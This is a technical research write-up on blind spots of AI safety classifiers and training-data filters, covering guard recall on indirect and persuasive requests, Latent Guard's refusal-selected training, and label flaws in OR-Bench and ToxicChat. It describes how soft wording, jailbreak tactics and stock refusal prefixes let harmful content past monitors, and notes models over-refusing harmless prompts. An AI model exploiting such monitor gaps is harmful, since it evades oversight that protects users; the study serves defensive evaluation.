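A training filter can usually tolerate more than 1% false positives. Karne reports that loosening the threshold doesn't close the gap between refused and answered requests, and every guard still caught refused indirect requests at a higher rate even when it flagged 10% of harmless chat. But for WildGuard the remaining gap was small. At 1% it missed 177 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, and at 10% it missed 39. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 at 1% and 272 at 10%. With extra labelling, a team using WildGuard could recover most of the missed requests, while a team using Llama Guard 3 would recover few.

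The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set it. Karne repeated the calibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of real chats, whose harmless prompts tend to score higher. Holding false positives to 1% on that log required higher thresholds, which raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 out of 344 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. Two teams could therefore use the same guard at the same nominal false positive rate and end up with quite different training sets.

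Karne tested whether flagging a prompt when either of two monitors flags it would reduce misses, using every pair among seven monitors: the four guards, two probes that read Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, a detector that also reads activations. With each pair held to a combined 1% false positive rate, none beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which missed 153. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. Combining all seven missed 184, more than the best single monitor.

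Karne concludes that the monitors miss the same prompts. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same prompt more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, but often only slightly. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed 163 requests, compared with 149 expected if their errors were unrelated. Pairing guards helps less than hoped mostly because they share a budget for flagging harmless prompts. To flag only 1% between them, each guard needs a stricter threshold, and soft requests are the first to fall below it. The best pair, with each guard at its own 1% threshold, missed 108 requests and flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Adding a second guard therefore helps about as much as slightly loosening the threshold on the first.

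Guards also miss some of the same requests outside Karne's rewrites. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) counted the persuasively worded harmful requests that a chat model answered and that both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard let through. It found 366, 411 and 568 such requests for three models.

### Does the guard read bluntness itself?

Guards may flag blunt requests more often simply because blunt wording gives them better evidence of what the user wants. Karne tested this explanation by changing Qwen3Guard's activations (the numbers inside the network as it reads a prompt) without changing the text.

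Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests, then added it to the guard's activations on the other half's indirect versions. Among the indirect versions that Gemma answers, the guard normally flags 26%. It flagged 91% with half of the average difference added and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

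Karne got stronger evidence from a second run, which computed the difference from harmless chat prompts that Claude had also put into three wordings. These prompts vary in bluntness but contain no harm for the guard to detect. Adding that difference in full still raised the flag rate from 26% to 96%. The result covers one guard and one kind of intervention, and Karne treats it as consistent with the other results rather than as proof. Still, such a large increase from harmless text is hard to explain unless the guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm.

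### Training on each wording

If a guard has learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, different training data might correct that. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. Each training run used equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows. After each run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts, so no run could raise its recall just by flagging more of everything.

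| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, harmless prompts with harm words | Recall, persuasive wordings | Recall, jailbreaks and adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% | 68% |
| Original wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% | 57% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 27% |
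| All three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% | 77% |
| All three wordings of harmful and harmless prompts | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% | 69% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 4% | 44% |

The last two columns show recall averaged over benchmarks that the guard had not trained on, after Karne removed near-duplicates of the training text. The harmless prompts with harm words come from XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written questions.

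Training on the original wordings raised recall on the answered indirect requests from 24% to 42%, while training on all three wordings raised it to 98%. Both runs had 1,350 harmful rows drawn from the same 450 requests, because Karne repeated each original three times in the first run. The difference therefore came from the variety of wording, not the amount of data. This is relevant to reweighting whole groups, discussed in the opening section, because extra weight acts much like repetition, and repeating the original wordings raised recall only to 42%.

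Training on the original wordings also lowered recall on the jailbreak and adversarial sets, from 68% to 57%. Benchmark requests are mostly direct or blunt, so training on them gives a guard more examples of the kind of prompt it already recognises, and apparently makes it a little worse at recognising other kinds.

The 98% may be too high, because Claude wrote almost all the indirect versions in both the training and the test data, and the guard may partly have learned Claude's way of being indirect. But recall on persuasive wordings, which come from an outside benchmark, also rose, from 8% to 58%, so a good deal of what the guard learned carried over.

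Some of that gain, though, came from the guard treating indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. The guard trained on all three wordings of the harmful requests flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts that Claude had made indirect, but only 0.7% of the same kind of prompt in its original wording. Every indirect rewrite in its training data had been labeled "unsafe". The usual threshold check would have missed this problem because it uses ordinary chat, where the guard behaved normally.

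For the next run, Karne replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless ones, each in three wordings. The false positive rate on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%, while recall on the answered indirect requests fell only to 89%. Recall on persuasive wordings fell further, from 58% to 36%, which suggests that part of the earlier gain came from flagging soft wording in general.

Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern in a repeat of the main runs, with larger changes. Its recall on the answered indirect requests was 5% before training, 41% after training on the original wordings, and 99% after training on all three. Its false positives on indirect harmless prompts reached 38%, but adding the harmless rewordings to the training data reduced them to 1.3%.

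None of these runs used a filtered pool, so they don't measure the harm a filter does. They compare a low and a high share of indirect requests, about 2% in the original wordings and a third in the three-wording set. Filtering the equal pool with Llama Guard 3 would leave a set with 8% indirect requests. Training on that set would give recall somewhere between 42% and 98%, but Karne's results don't show where. It might be near the top, because 8% of 1,350 rows is still more than a hundred indirect examples, and a fine-tuned model sometimes needs few. But those examples would be ones Llama Guard 3 already recognises. Karne released the requests with their scores, so testing this would take little more than dropping the low-scoring rows and running the training again.

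### How OR-Bench got its "safe" labels

After training on the original wordings, the guard flagged 13.7% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 0.4%. Its harmless training examples were ordinary chat prompts, which seldom contain words like "kill" or "bomb", so it had learned to treat those words alone as unsafe. The standard fix is to add hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 of these from OR-Bench, recall on the answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%.

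*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often chat models refuse requests that they should answer. It uses 80,000 automatically generated prompts that look harmful but aren't. Mixtral, which has few safety restrictions, first wrote 2,000 openly harmful requests in each of ten categories. It then turned each one into five new prompts on the border between safe and harmful. It was instructed to avoid reassuring words such as "legal" and openly harmful ones such as "malicious", and to use words of similar meaning instead.

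Three language models then voted on each prompt, and a majority was enough to label it safe. If a prompt lost the vote, Mistral-7B, a model with little safety training, answered it, and the prompt still entered the benchmark as safe if the three judges found the answer harmless. Cui and colleagues added this step because the judges tended to react to single keywords, but it makes the label of a prompt that lost the vote depend on how Mistral happened to reply. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, criticise OR-Bench for this and report finding many unsafe prompts among those labelled safe.

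How many prompts are mislabelled depends heavily on who judges them. Cui and colleagues tested their judges on 100 prompts, and the judges passed 16% of the harmful ones as safe. The published rates are consistent with a sample containing 25 harmful prompts, in which case 16% would be four prompts. Assuming that 10% of prompts are harmful before the judges vote, Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts kept are harmful. They also asked two experts about the hard set, which contains 1,319 prompts that at least three strong models refuse, and the experts flagged 2.9%.

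In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a tenth of that hard set to 20 volunteers. By majority vote, the volunteers considered about half of the "safe" prompts harmful. Opinion was nearly evenly split on 32% of the prompts.

There are reasons to doubt both figures. The papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues share two authors, and both present tools meant to improve on OR-Bench. The volunteers also judged whether a prompt was toxic, whereas Cui and colleagues call a prompt safe if a helpful and harmless answer to it exists. A shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for is safe by that definition, but volunteers might call it toxic. The two estimates also conflict less than they seem to. If 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts are harmful, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Strong models refuse harmful prompts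 more readily than safe ones, so selecting for refusals would concentrate the labelling errors in the hard set.

The split opinions show that many of these prompts are borderline requests in the strict sense, and the dataset gives them all the same label.

Karne's last run in the table suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause of the collapse. In that run, Karne added the same 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the harmful requests in all three wordings. A guard that trains on harmful requests marked safe will learn to pass them, so wrong labels should have lowered recall here too. But recall on the answered indirect requests, a style for which the guard had seen harmful examples, stayed at 91%. Recall on persuasive wordings, a similar style for which it had seen none, fell from 36% to 4%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts and persuasive attacks share a register, roundabout and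 close to harm, and that the guard learned to discount it whatever the request.

### A style under one label

Karne draws a general rule from these runs: "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut." The guard learned a different shortcut each time. When the training data had softly worded harmful prompts but no softly worded harmless ones, it learned to treat soft wording as a sign of harm. Training on OR-Bench taught it the reverse. When the data contrasted harmful requests with ordinary chat, it learned to treat certain words as signs of harm.

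In a further run, Karne replaced all the ordinary harmless training prompts with safe requests built around harm words. False positives on XSTest fell to 0.3%. But the guard had never trained on ordinary chat labelled safe, and it gave 7 to 11% of ordinary chat prompts a score near 1. Keeping false positives at 1% meant raising the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall on the answered indirect requests to 40%.

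The best compromise Karne found combined both kinds of harmless prompt, each in three wordings, with a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless prompts. This cut false positives on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, with recall on the answered indirect requests at 88%, but recall on persuasive wordings dropped to 23%.

Other datasets show the same pattern, including WildJailbreak, where training on the harmful prompts alone led the model to refuse many harmless ones in the same style. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in answers. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". Feng and colleagues added stock refusal phrases to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7%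 of the answers, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. Two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0, whose builders had added a wider range of safe answers, changed their verdicts about 5% of the time, hardly more than with neutral sentences. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the rule but doesn't isolate its effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied defences for AI agents that were trained on data in which certain trigger words appeared with attacks. It reports that these defences missed 73 to 86% of attacks that avoided those words and refused 25 to 71% of harmless content.

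A filter that recognises harmful requests by their blunt wording can create this kind of one-sided data by accident. It removes soft requests from the harmful half of a training set. The harmless half usually comes from ordinary chat, where people often ask for things indirectly, and the filter leaves those requests in. After filtering, soft wording appears mostly under the "safe" label, and OR-Bench pushed Karne's guard in the same direction. A team can check for this before training by comparing the share of indirect prompts under each label, and can correct it by rewording examples under whichever label has too few.

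The imbalance becomes much worse if the team labels the discarded examples safe without reading them. At Karne's threshold, Llama Guard 3 would keep about 97 of the 647 indirect requests and discard about 550. The new guard would then train on nearly six harmful indirect requests labeled "safe" for every one labeled "unsafe". These labels would be plainly wrong, whereas the OR-Bench labels that caused damage are at least arguable.

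## Latent Guard: a detector trained only on requests the model refused

A team can filter harmful prompts without a classifier by sending each one to the chat model and keeping those it refuses. This reverses the Tulu2 step in WildTeaming, which kept prompts that drew a harmful answer. The filter would defeat the purpose of adversarial training, because it removes every prompt that makes the model fail. The damage is less obvious when the prompts are used to train a detector. Latent Guard was trained on prompts selected this way, and its results barely changed when other researchers loosened the selection.

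Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, proposed Latent Guard after finding that a chat model's activations represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again a few fixed formatting tokens later, immediately before the reply. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests.

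If that is right, selecting by refusal should reduce a detector's performance only slightly, provided that it reads the end of the instruction. The refused requests can substitute for the answered ones because both look harmful there.

### The scoring rule

Latent Guard stores two averages for each layer of the model, one over harmful examples and one over harmless examples. It then checks which average a new prompt's activations resemble more:

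$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{+}\big)-\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt *x* at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the harmful and harmless averages. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The rule averages the difference between the two cosines over all layers and flags the prompt if the result is zero or more.

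In the basic version, the harmful average comes from 100 requests in the benchmarks AdvBench and JailbreakBench that the model refused. The harmless average comes from 100 ordinary requests that it answered. Zhao and colleagues' full recipe enlarges the harmful pool before drawing the 100, adding both harmful requests that the model answered and requests from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, that it refused.

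Zhao and colleagues report early results of 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 on persuasively worded requests that had got past the chat model Qwen2.

### Putting the answered requests back

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 open models and varied its training set. They tested it on 1,712 harmful prompts reworded with slang, misspellings, persuasion or jailbreak tactics, and on 536 harmless prompts that either used the same jailbreak tactics or contained alarming words.

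Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Every activation-based detector reached at least 0.998 on ordinary held-out prompts, so faults in a training set could not show up there. Latent Guard's median on the reworded prompts was 0.62.

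The table gives results, read at the end of the instruction, for four training sets of about 100 harmful examples each. "Disguised" prompts use jailbreak tactics, and the last two columns use the published threshold of zero.

| Harmful training examples | AUROC | AUROC lost to persuasive wording | Disguised harmful prompts missed | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests only | 0.625 | 0.142 | 38% | 45% |
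| Refused requests plus all the additions | 0.624 | 0.129 | 22% | 67% |
| 100 drawn from the enlarged pool | 0.626 | 0.128 | 26% | 65% |
| Curated from more sources, no refusal filter | 0.628 | 0.157 | 39% | 43% |

Adding the answered requests moved AUROC by at most 0.006. The curated set, chosen without regard to the model's replies, did no better. In a variant of Latent Guard that rescales the activations and skips the early layers, the original recipe beat the curated set by 0.014.

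Adding the answered requests hardly changed the harmful set, so the result doesn't show that selection by refusal is harmless. Chat models answer almost nothing in AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so there were few answered requests to put back, and refused requests still made up at least 95% of the enlarged harmful set for 14 of the 15 models. If 5% of the examples are answered requests, the harmful average moves only a twentieth of the way from the average of the refused requests towards that of the answered ones.

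The curated set has the same problem. Mishra and colleagues held back some harmful prompts from its sources for testing, and the median model refused 94% of them. The filter would therefore discard only about six of every hundred examples. By contrast, the median model refused only 32% of the harmful test prompts that had been reworded. If the training set had been drawn from prompts like those, the model would have answered most of them, and dropping the answered ones would have been a real test of the filter's effect.

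The threshold results show a large change that AUROC does not. With the additions, Latent Guard missed fewer disguised harmful prompts but flagged about two thirds of the disguised harmless ones, up from 45%. Nearly all the examples were still refusals, so the extra SORRY-Bench requests probably caused most of this shift. The source of the requests seems to have mattered more than whether the model refused them.

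Some evidence also suggests that refused requests are not good stand-ins for the harmful requests a model answers. On a separate set of prompts, Mishra and colleagues paired harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests it answered, and compared their Latent Guard scores. The refused request scored higher in 71% of pairs, whereas perfect stand-ins would give 50%. The figure fell to 59% when they compared only requests that equally many of the other models refused. So the answered requests look different at the end of the instruction, mostly in ways that also make other models less likely to refuse them.

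### A simple detector and a small training set

The missing examples might have helped a detector that could use them. Latent Guard reduces all its harmful examples to one average per layer, so with 100 examples, an unusual disguise affects the detector only through its 1% share of that average. Its AUROC was only slightly higher with 2,000 curated examples of each class (0.65) than with 100 (0.63).

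A linear probe trained on the same 2,000 examples reached an AUROC of 0.81. It reads one layer and learns how much weight to give each activation. Mishra and colleagues measured the effects of these two advantages separately. When they kept the difference between the averages but read it at a single layer, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Learning the weights raised it to about 0.81. More than half the improvement therefore came from reading one layer instead of averaging over all of them.

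Classifiers that did not use the model's activations also learned more from these examples. One that used only the words and word pairs in each prompt reached 0.75, and one that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text reached 0.79. The training set evidently contained useful information that Latent Guard discarded.

That is strong evidence that the detector was too simple, though using a probe does not by itself solve the problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data were 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on new data.

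The probe's 0.81 also doesn't measure how much the refusal filter hurt detection. The 2,000 harmful examples were still mostly ones that models refuse. The harmless half had changed as well, and most of it now came from benchmarks of safe requests that sound harmful. Either change in the data, or the larger number of examples, could have helped the probe.

A fairer comparison holds the size at 100. The next table shows the share of harmful reworded prompts that each detector caught when it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the chat model refused, typically 4.5%. The chat model refused 32.1% of the harmful reworded prompts.

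| Examples per class | Latent Guard | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100, harmful ones all refused | 22.5% | 27.6% |
| 100, curated | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| 500, curated | 21.6% | 36.6% |
| 2,000, curated | 24.1% | 31.5% |

At 100 examples, dropping the refusal filter did not improve either detector. The probe improved unevenly with more data. Differences of a few points mean little because each model's threshold was set using only about 24 harmless prompts.

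The probe's learned weights show why 100 examples were too few to test it properly. After training on the original 100, the weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the difference between Latent Guard's two averages (a cosine of 0.999). With 2,000 examples, the cosine fell to 0.32. The probe could have learned a different direction from the start, but the small set had no data that would move the weights toward one.

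The research lacks a probe trained on 2,000 harmful requests, all of which the model refused. Mishra and colleagues couldn't build that set because only 292 AdvBench and JailbreakBench prompts were available for training. More examples clearly don't help Latent Guard much, but it is still unknown how much selecting by refusal would hurt a more capable detector.

### The last position before the reply

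Moving the same detector to the last position before the reply seems to solve the problem. With the same 200 training examples, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.78, and Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful reworded prompts, a larger share than the model refused.

But the model refused every harmful training example and answered every harmless one, so the average activations of the two groups differ in refusal as much as in harm. The detector can't separate the two differences using these examples. The activations just before the reply must encode the model's decision about how to begin it, and that decision accounts for most of the difference between the averages.

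Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's detector separates the prompts that A refused from those that B refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B's detector. Their statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

The statistic is zero if both detectors give each prompt the same score, because any success in predicting A's refusals is then an equal failure in predicting B's. It is positive when each detector predicts its own model's refusals. On the reworded prompts, the median was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 at the last position. The statistic was 0.49 for the model's probability of opening with a refusal, which measures the decision directly.

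The last-position detector also copies the model's mistakes. Qwen3-8B at first declined to "create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination", and the detector flagged that prompt. Across models, it typically caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered.

Even that 18% makes the detector look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Another language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much of the detector's apparent gain over the model therefore came from refusals that the phrase list had missed.

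Training on 2,000 curated examples did not change what Latent Guard tracked at this position, and its statistic stayed at 0.41. The linear probe tracked the model's decision less closely with curated examples. Its statistic fell from 0.35 with the refused-only set to 0.25 with 100 curated examples and 0.12 with 2,000. The drop from 0.35 to 0.25, between the two small sets, is the best sign that the refusal filter itself affected what a detector learned, but it is fragile because a different rule for choosing the probe's settings gave 0.44 on the same 100 curated examples. The probe also lost its advantage as its statistic fell, and with 2,000 examples it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the model's refusals did.

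### From refusals to classifier scores

Loosening Latent Guard's selection had a small effect, but a team with a classifier filter can learn very little from this, because there was almost nothing in the pool for the filter to remove. The same filter would remove far more from a pool with softer wording. In Karne's set of requests in three wordings, keeping only what Gemma refused would remove the 423 prompts it answered and cut the share of indirect prompts from 33% to 20%. A team should count what the filter discarded before taking reassurance from an experiment in which filtering made no difference.

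The detector matters too. A few unusual examples could hardly change Latent Guard, but a fine-tuned guard can change a lot with its training data, as Qwen3Guard did in Karne's training runs.

The confusion between harm and refusal is more likely to carry over. Karne found that guards catch refused requests more often than answered ones, so a classifier filter partly selects by refusal even if nobody consults the chat model. A detector trained on the kept set can then serve as the next filter and repeat the selection. About 68% of the harmful reworded prompts in Mishra and colleagues' test counted as answered. If a team filtered them with the last-position detector, answered prompts would make up about 29% of the kept prompts, according to the kept-mix formula.

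Selection by refusal has one advantage over a fixed classifier because its blind spots depend on the model. For every pair of models that Mishra and colleagues compared, there were at least 115 prompts that only one of the two refused. A team that collects refusals from several models can therefore recover some requests that any one of them would have answered, but it still misses requests that all of them answer.

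## ToxicChat: leaving low-scoring prompts unread

ToxicChat's filter removed about three fifths of the prompts it scored, whereas the refusal filter behind Latent Guard had almost nothing to remove. The ToxicChat team labelled the removed prompts non-toxic without reading them. This is the most dangerous way to treat discarded prompts, but it probably did little damage here because the team set the filter's threshold extremely low.

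ToxicChat is a public dataset of 10,166 prompts that people typed into an online demo of Vicuna, an open chat model, in spring 2023. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled each prompt toxic or non-toxic, counting offensive, sexist and hateful content, among other things, as toxic. They also marked "jailbreaking" prompts, which use seemingly harmless text to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. These are the dataset's nearest equivalent to disguised requests.

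Only about 7% of the prompts were toxic. To avoid reading so many non-toxic prompts, the ToxicChat team scored them all with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and skipped those that scored below $10^{-1.43}$, or about 0.037. In the first stage, this removed 4,668 of 7,599 prompts and left 2,931 to read. In a second stage, the team labelled another 2,756 by hand.

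### The trial behind the threshold

The team chose the threshold after a trial in which four researchers labelled the same 720 prompts. A prompt counted as toxic if at least three of them labelled it toxic. The team then compared these labels with scores from Perspective and from OpenAI's moderation tool. Neither tool separated toxic from non-toxic prompts cleanly at any threshold, but very low scores were a fairly reliable sign that a prompt was non-toxic. If the team tolerated 1% of toxic prompts in each band of scores, Perspective could clear 61% of the prompts and OpenAI's tool 40%.

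At the chosen threshold, Perspective missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, which Lin and colleagues considered acceptable. (Their toxicity rate of 7.22% implies 52 toxic prompts rather than 48, but this barely changes the result.)

One miss in 48 is a miss rate of 2.1%, but 48 prompts are too few to pin it down. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the miss rate *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{48} + 48\,p\,(1-p)^{47} = 0.025$$

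The left side is the chance of missing at most one toxic prompt in 48. Solving the equation gives an upper end of 11.1%, and a similar calculation gives a lower end of 0.05%.

At the trial's toxicity rate, the first-stage pool would contain about 549 toxic prompts. If so, the best estimate is that 11 of them were among the 4,668 prompts nobody read. The upper end of the interval is 61, which would still be only 1.3% of the unread prompts.

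The true miss rate could be even higher, because the team chose the threshold using the same 720 prompts it used to estimate that rate. A threshold chosen to perform well on one sample usually performs a little worse on another.

The trial also provides little evidence about jailbreaking prompts. They make up about a quarter of the toxic prompts in the full dataset, so the trial probably contained about a dozen. If Perspective missed none of twelve, the interval for its miss rate on them reaches 26%, and if the single miss was a jailbreaking prompt, it reaches 38%. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A long prompt could therefore score low if its toxic part came after that point.

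Lin and colleagues defend the threshold partly by noting that a 1% error is small compared with the disagreement between their own annotators, who agreed 96.11% of the time. This is a reasonable defence of the labels' overall quality. But disagreements between careful readers are mostly about borderline prompts and can go either way, while the filter's errors are all toxic prompts that Perspective failed to recognise.

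### The same classifier at 0.7

Lin and colleagues also tested Perspective as a detector, at the 0.7 threshold its website recommended. It caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts and 1.2% of the jailbreaking ones. OpenAI's moderation tool, with its 2023 default settings, caught 11.7% and 10.5%. The jailbreaking percentages would fit a test set with 86 such prompts, of which Perspective would have caught one and OpenAI's tool nine.

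The next table projects what each setting would have done as a filter on the 7,599 first-stage prompts, assuming that 549 were toxic.

| Filter | Recall, toxic prompts | Prompts left to read | Toxic prompts kept | Toxic prompts discarded | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective at 0.037 | 98% | 2,931 | 538 | 11 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's tool, default | 11.7% | 76 | 64 | 485 | 6.4% |
| Perspective at 0.7 | 2.7% | 16 | 15 | 534 | 7.0% |

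At a Perspective threshold of 0.7, the discarded prompts are almost as toxic as the unfiltered pool, so the filter has done little except discard data. A team that checked only the kept prompts would still be pleased with the filter, because about nine in ten of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

The two default settings would do harm mainly by reducing the number of toxic prompts kept. By the kept-mix formula, OpenAI's tool would reduce the jailbreaking share of the toxic prompts only from about 25% to 22%, because it missed jailbreaking and other toxic prompts about equally often. Perspective at 0.7 would reduce the share to about 11%, though that estimate is based on one detected prompt.

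Recall at the default threshold was also a poor predictor of which tool would make the better filter. OpenAI's tool caught four times as many toxic prompts as Perspective at that threshold, but Perspective could safely clear 50% more prompts. This kind of filter needs to be accurate on the prompts it scores lowest, which that recall figure doesn't measure.

Because the threshold is low, about a third of the non-toxic prompts also pass the filter. Annotators therefore had to read five or six prompts for each toxic one, still far fewer than the fourteen they would have read without the filter.

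Teams can't simply copy the 0.037 threshold, however. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, so a score of 0.037 doesn't mean a 3.7% chance of toxicity. In the trial, one of the roughly 437 prompts below that threshold was toxic, or 0.2%. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so a threshold that was safe one month might not be safe a year later. When other researchers rescored an older benchmark, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way.

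### What the unread prompts teach

When Lin and colleagues announced the dataset, they reported that people had annotated 5,634 of its 10,166 prompts. The other 4,532 are labelled "non-toxic" only because Perspective scored them low. If about 11 of them are toxic, that is a small error compared with the roughly 720 prompts correctly labelled toxic. With a threshold of 0.7, the same rule would have mislabelled 97% of the toxic prompts in the first stage, and a classifier trained on the result would have learned to label toxic prompts as non-toxic.

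The errors are concentrated among low-scoring prompts, though. The second stage seems to have included prompts regardless of their score. If all 2,756 had scored above 0.037, about 18% of them would have been toxic and the whole dataset's toxicity rate would be about 10%, but it is 7.1%. So people probably read roughly 1,700 second-stage prompts that scored below 0.037, while 4,668 went unread. Whatever the true miss rate is, then, nearly three quarters of the toxic prompts below 0.037 are labelled non-toxic. A new classifier is trained on about three wrong labels for every right one among these toxic prompts, although there are very few of them.

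Classifiers trained on the dataset still learned a great deal that Perspective had missed. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on half of ToxicChat and tested it on the other half. It caught 68.7% of the toxic prompts and 83.5% of the jailbreaking ones. When trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, the same model caught 37.2% and 5.1%. This is good evidence that a weak detector can be a tolerable filter when its threshold is low enough to keep the hard cases in the dataset.

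The 83.5% may be too high. The jailbreaking examples printed in the paper all ask the chatbot to play an unrestricted character, so a random split could put near-copies in both halves.

Newer classifiers are still trained on these labels. For example, the model card for *opus moderation 4 large* lists ToxicChat among the sources of the model's roughly 310,000 training rows.

### Recall without the prompts nobody read

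Lin and colleagues say that they scored detectors only on the prompts that people had annotated, because the rest were so likely to be non-toxic that including them would make little difference. But if *h* is the share of all toxic prompts that nobody read, a detector's true recall is

$$R_{\text{true}} = (1-h)\,R_{\text{read}} + h\,R_{\text{unread}}$$

The test measures only $R_{\text{read}}$. A detector that makes the same mistakes as Perspective has a low $R_{\text{unread}}$, so its measured recall is too high. Measured recall is too low for a detector that recognises what Perspective misses.

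With 11 unread toxic prompts, *h* is about 1.5%. Two detectors that tie at a measured recall of 68.7% could then differ by at most 1.5 points in true recall, which hardly matters. At the upper end of the trial's interval, *h* is about 7.6%, and the tied detectors could have true recalls of 63.5% and 71.1%, a gap large enough to reverse a close ranking. The possible gap is larger for jailbreaking prompts alone, because the trial's estimate of their miss rate is so imprecise.

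Adding the unread prompts to the test as "non-toxic" doesn't help. Recall stays the same because none of them carries a toxic label, and a detector that correctly flags a toxic one gets a false positive. This may have happened in the original tests. HateBERT, one of the detectors, has a published recall of 77.3% and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 6.3%. At those rates, it would have flagged about 4,400 prompts in the test half, but people had annotated only about 2,800 prompts in that half if the split was random, as the paper describes.

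Artificial Analysis' later *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guards on 5,083 ToxicChat test prompts, which it describes as having human labels. If the unread prompts are spread evenly between the training and test halves, over 2,200 of those have only a label from Perspective. When a guard flags a toxic prompt that the filter missed, the benchmark counts it as a false positive, so guards that catch more of these prompts are penalised more. Five or six such prompts would barely affect the precision of a guard that performed like the RoBERTa model. If there were 30 and the guard flagged them all, its true precision would be about 85% instead of the measured 76%.

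Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop on a larger scale. Of 223 papers that used Perspective, they found 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that when one tool both filters the training data and grades the resulting models, the process rewards the tool's errors instead of catching them.

### Later releases and a label audit

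The team released a revised version, ToxicChat (0124), in early 2024. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports results on it but doesn't list the labels that changed, so readers can't tell from the card whether anyone went back to the skipped prompts. The results are another example of how much a detector's recall can change. OpenAI's moderation tool, updated that January and used with a threshold of 0.02, caught 69.9% of the toxic prompts, up from 11.7% in the original tests. The model, the threshold and the dataset version had all changed, so the card doesn't show how much of the gain came from the threshold. Precision fell from 84.3% to 54.8%, which suggests that much of it did.

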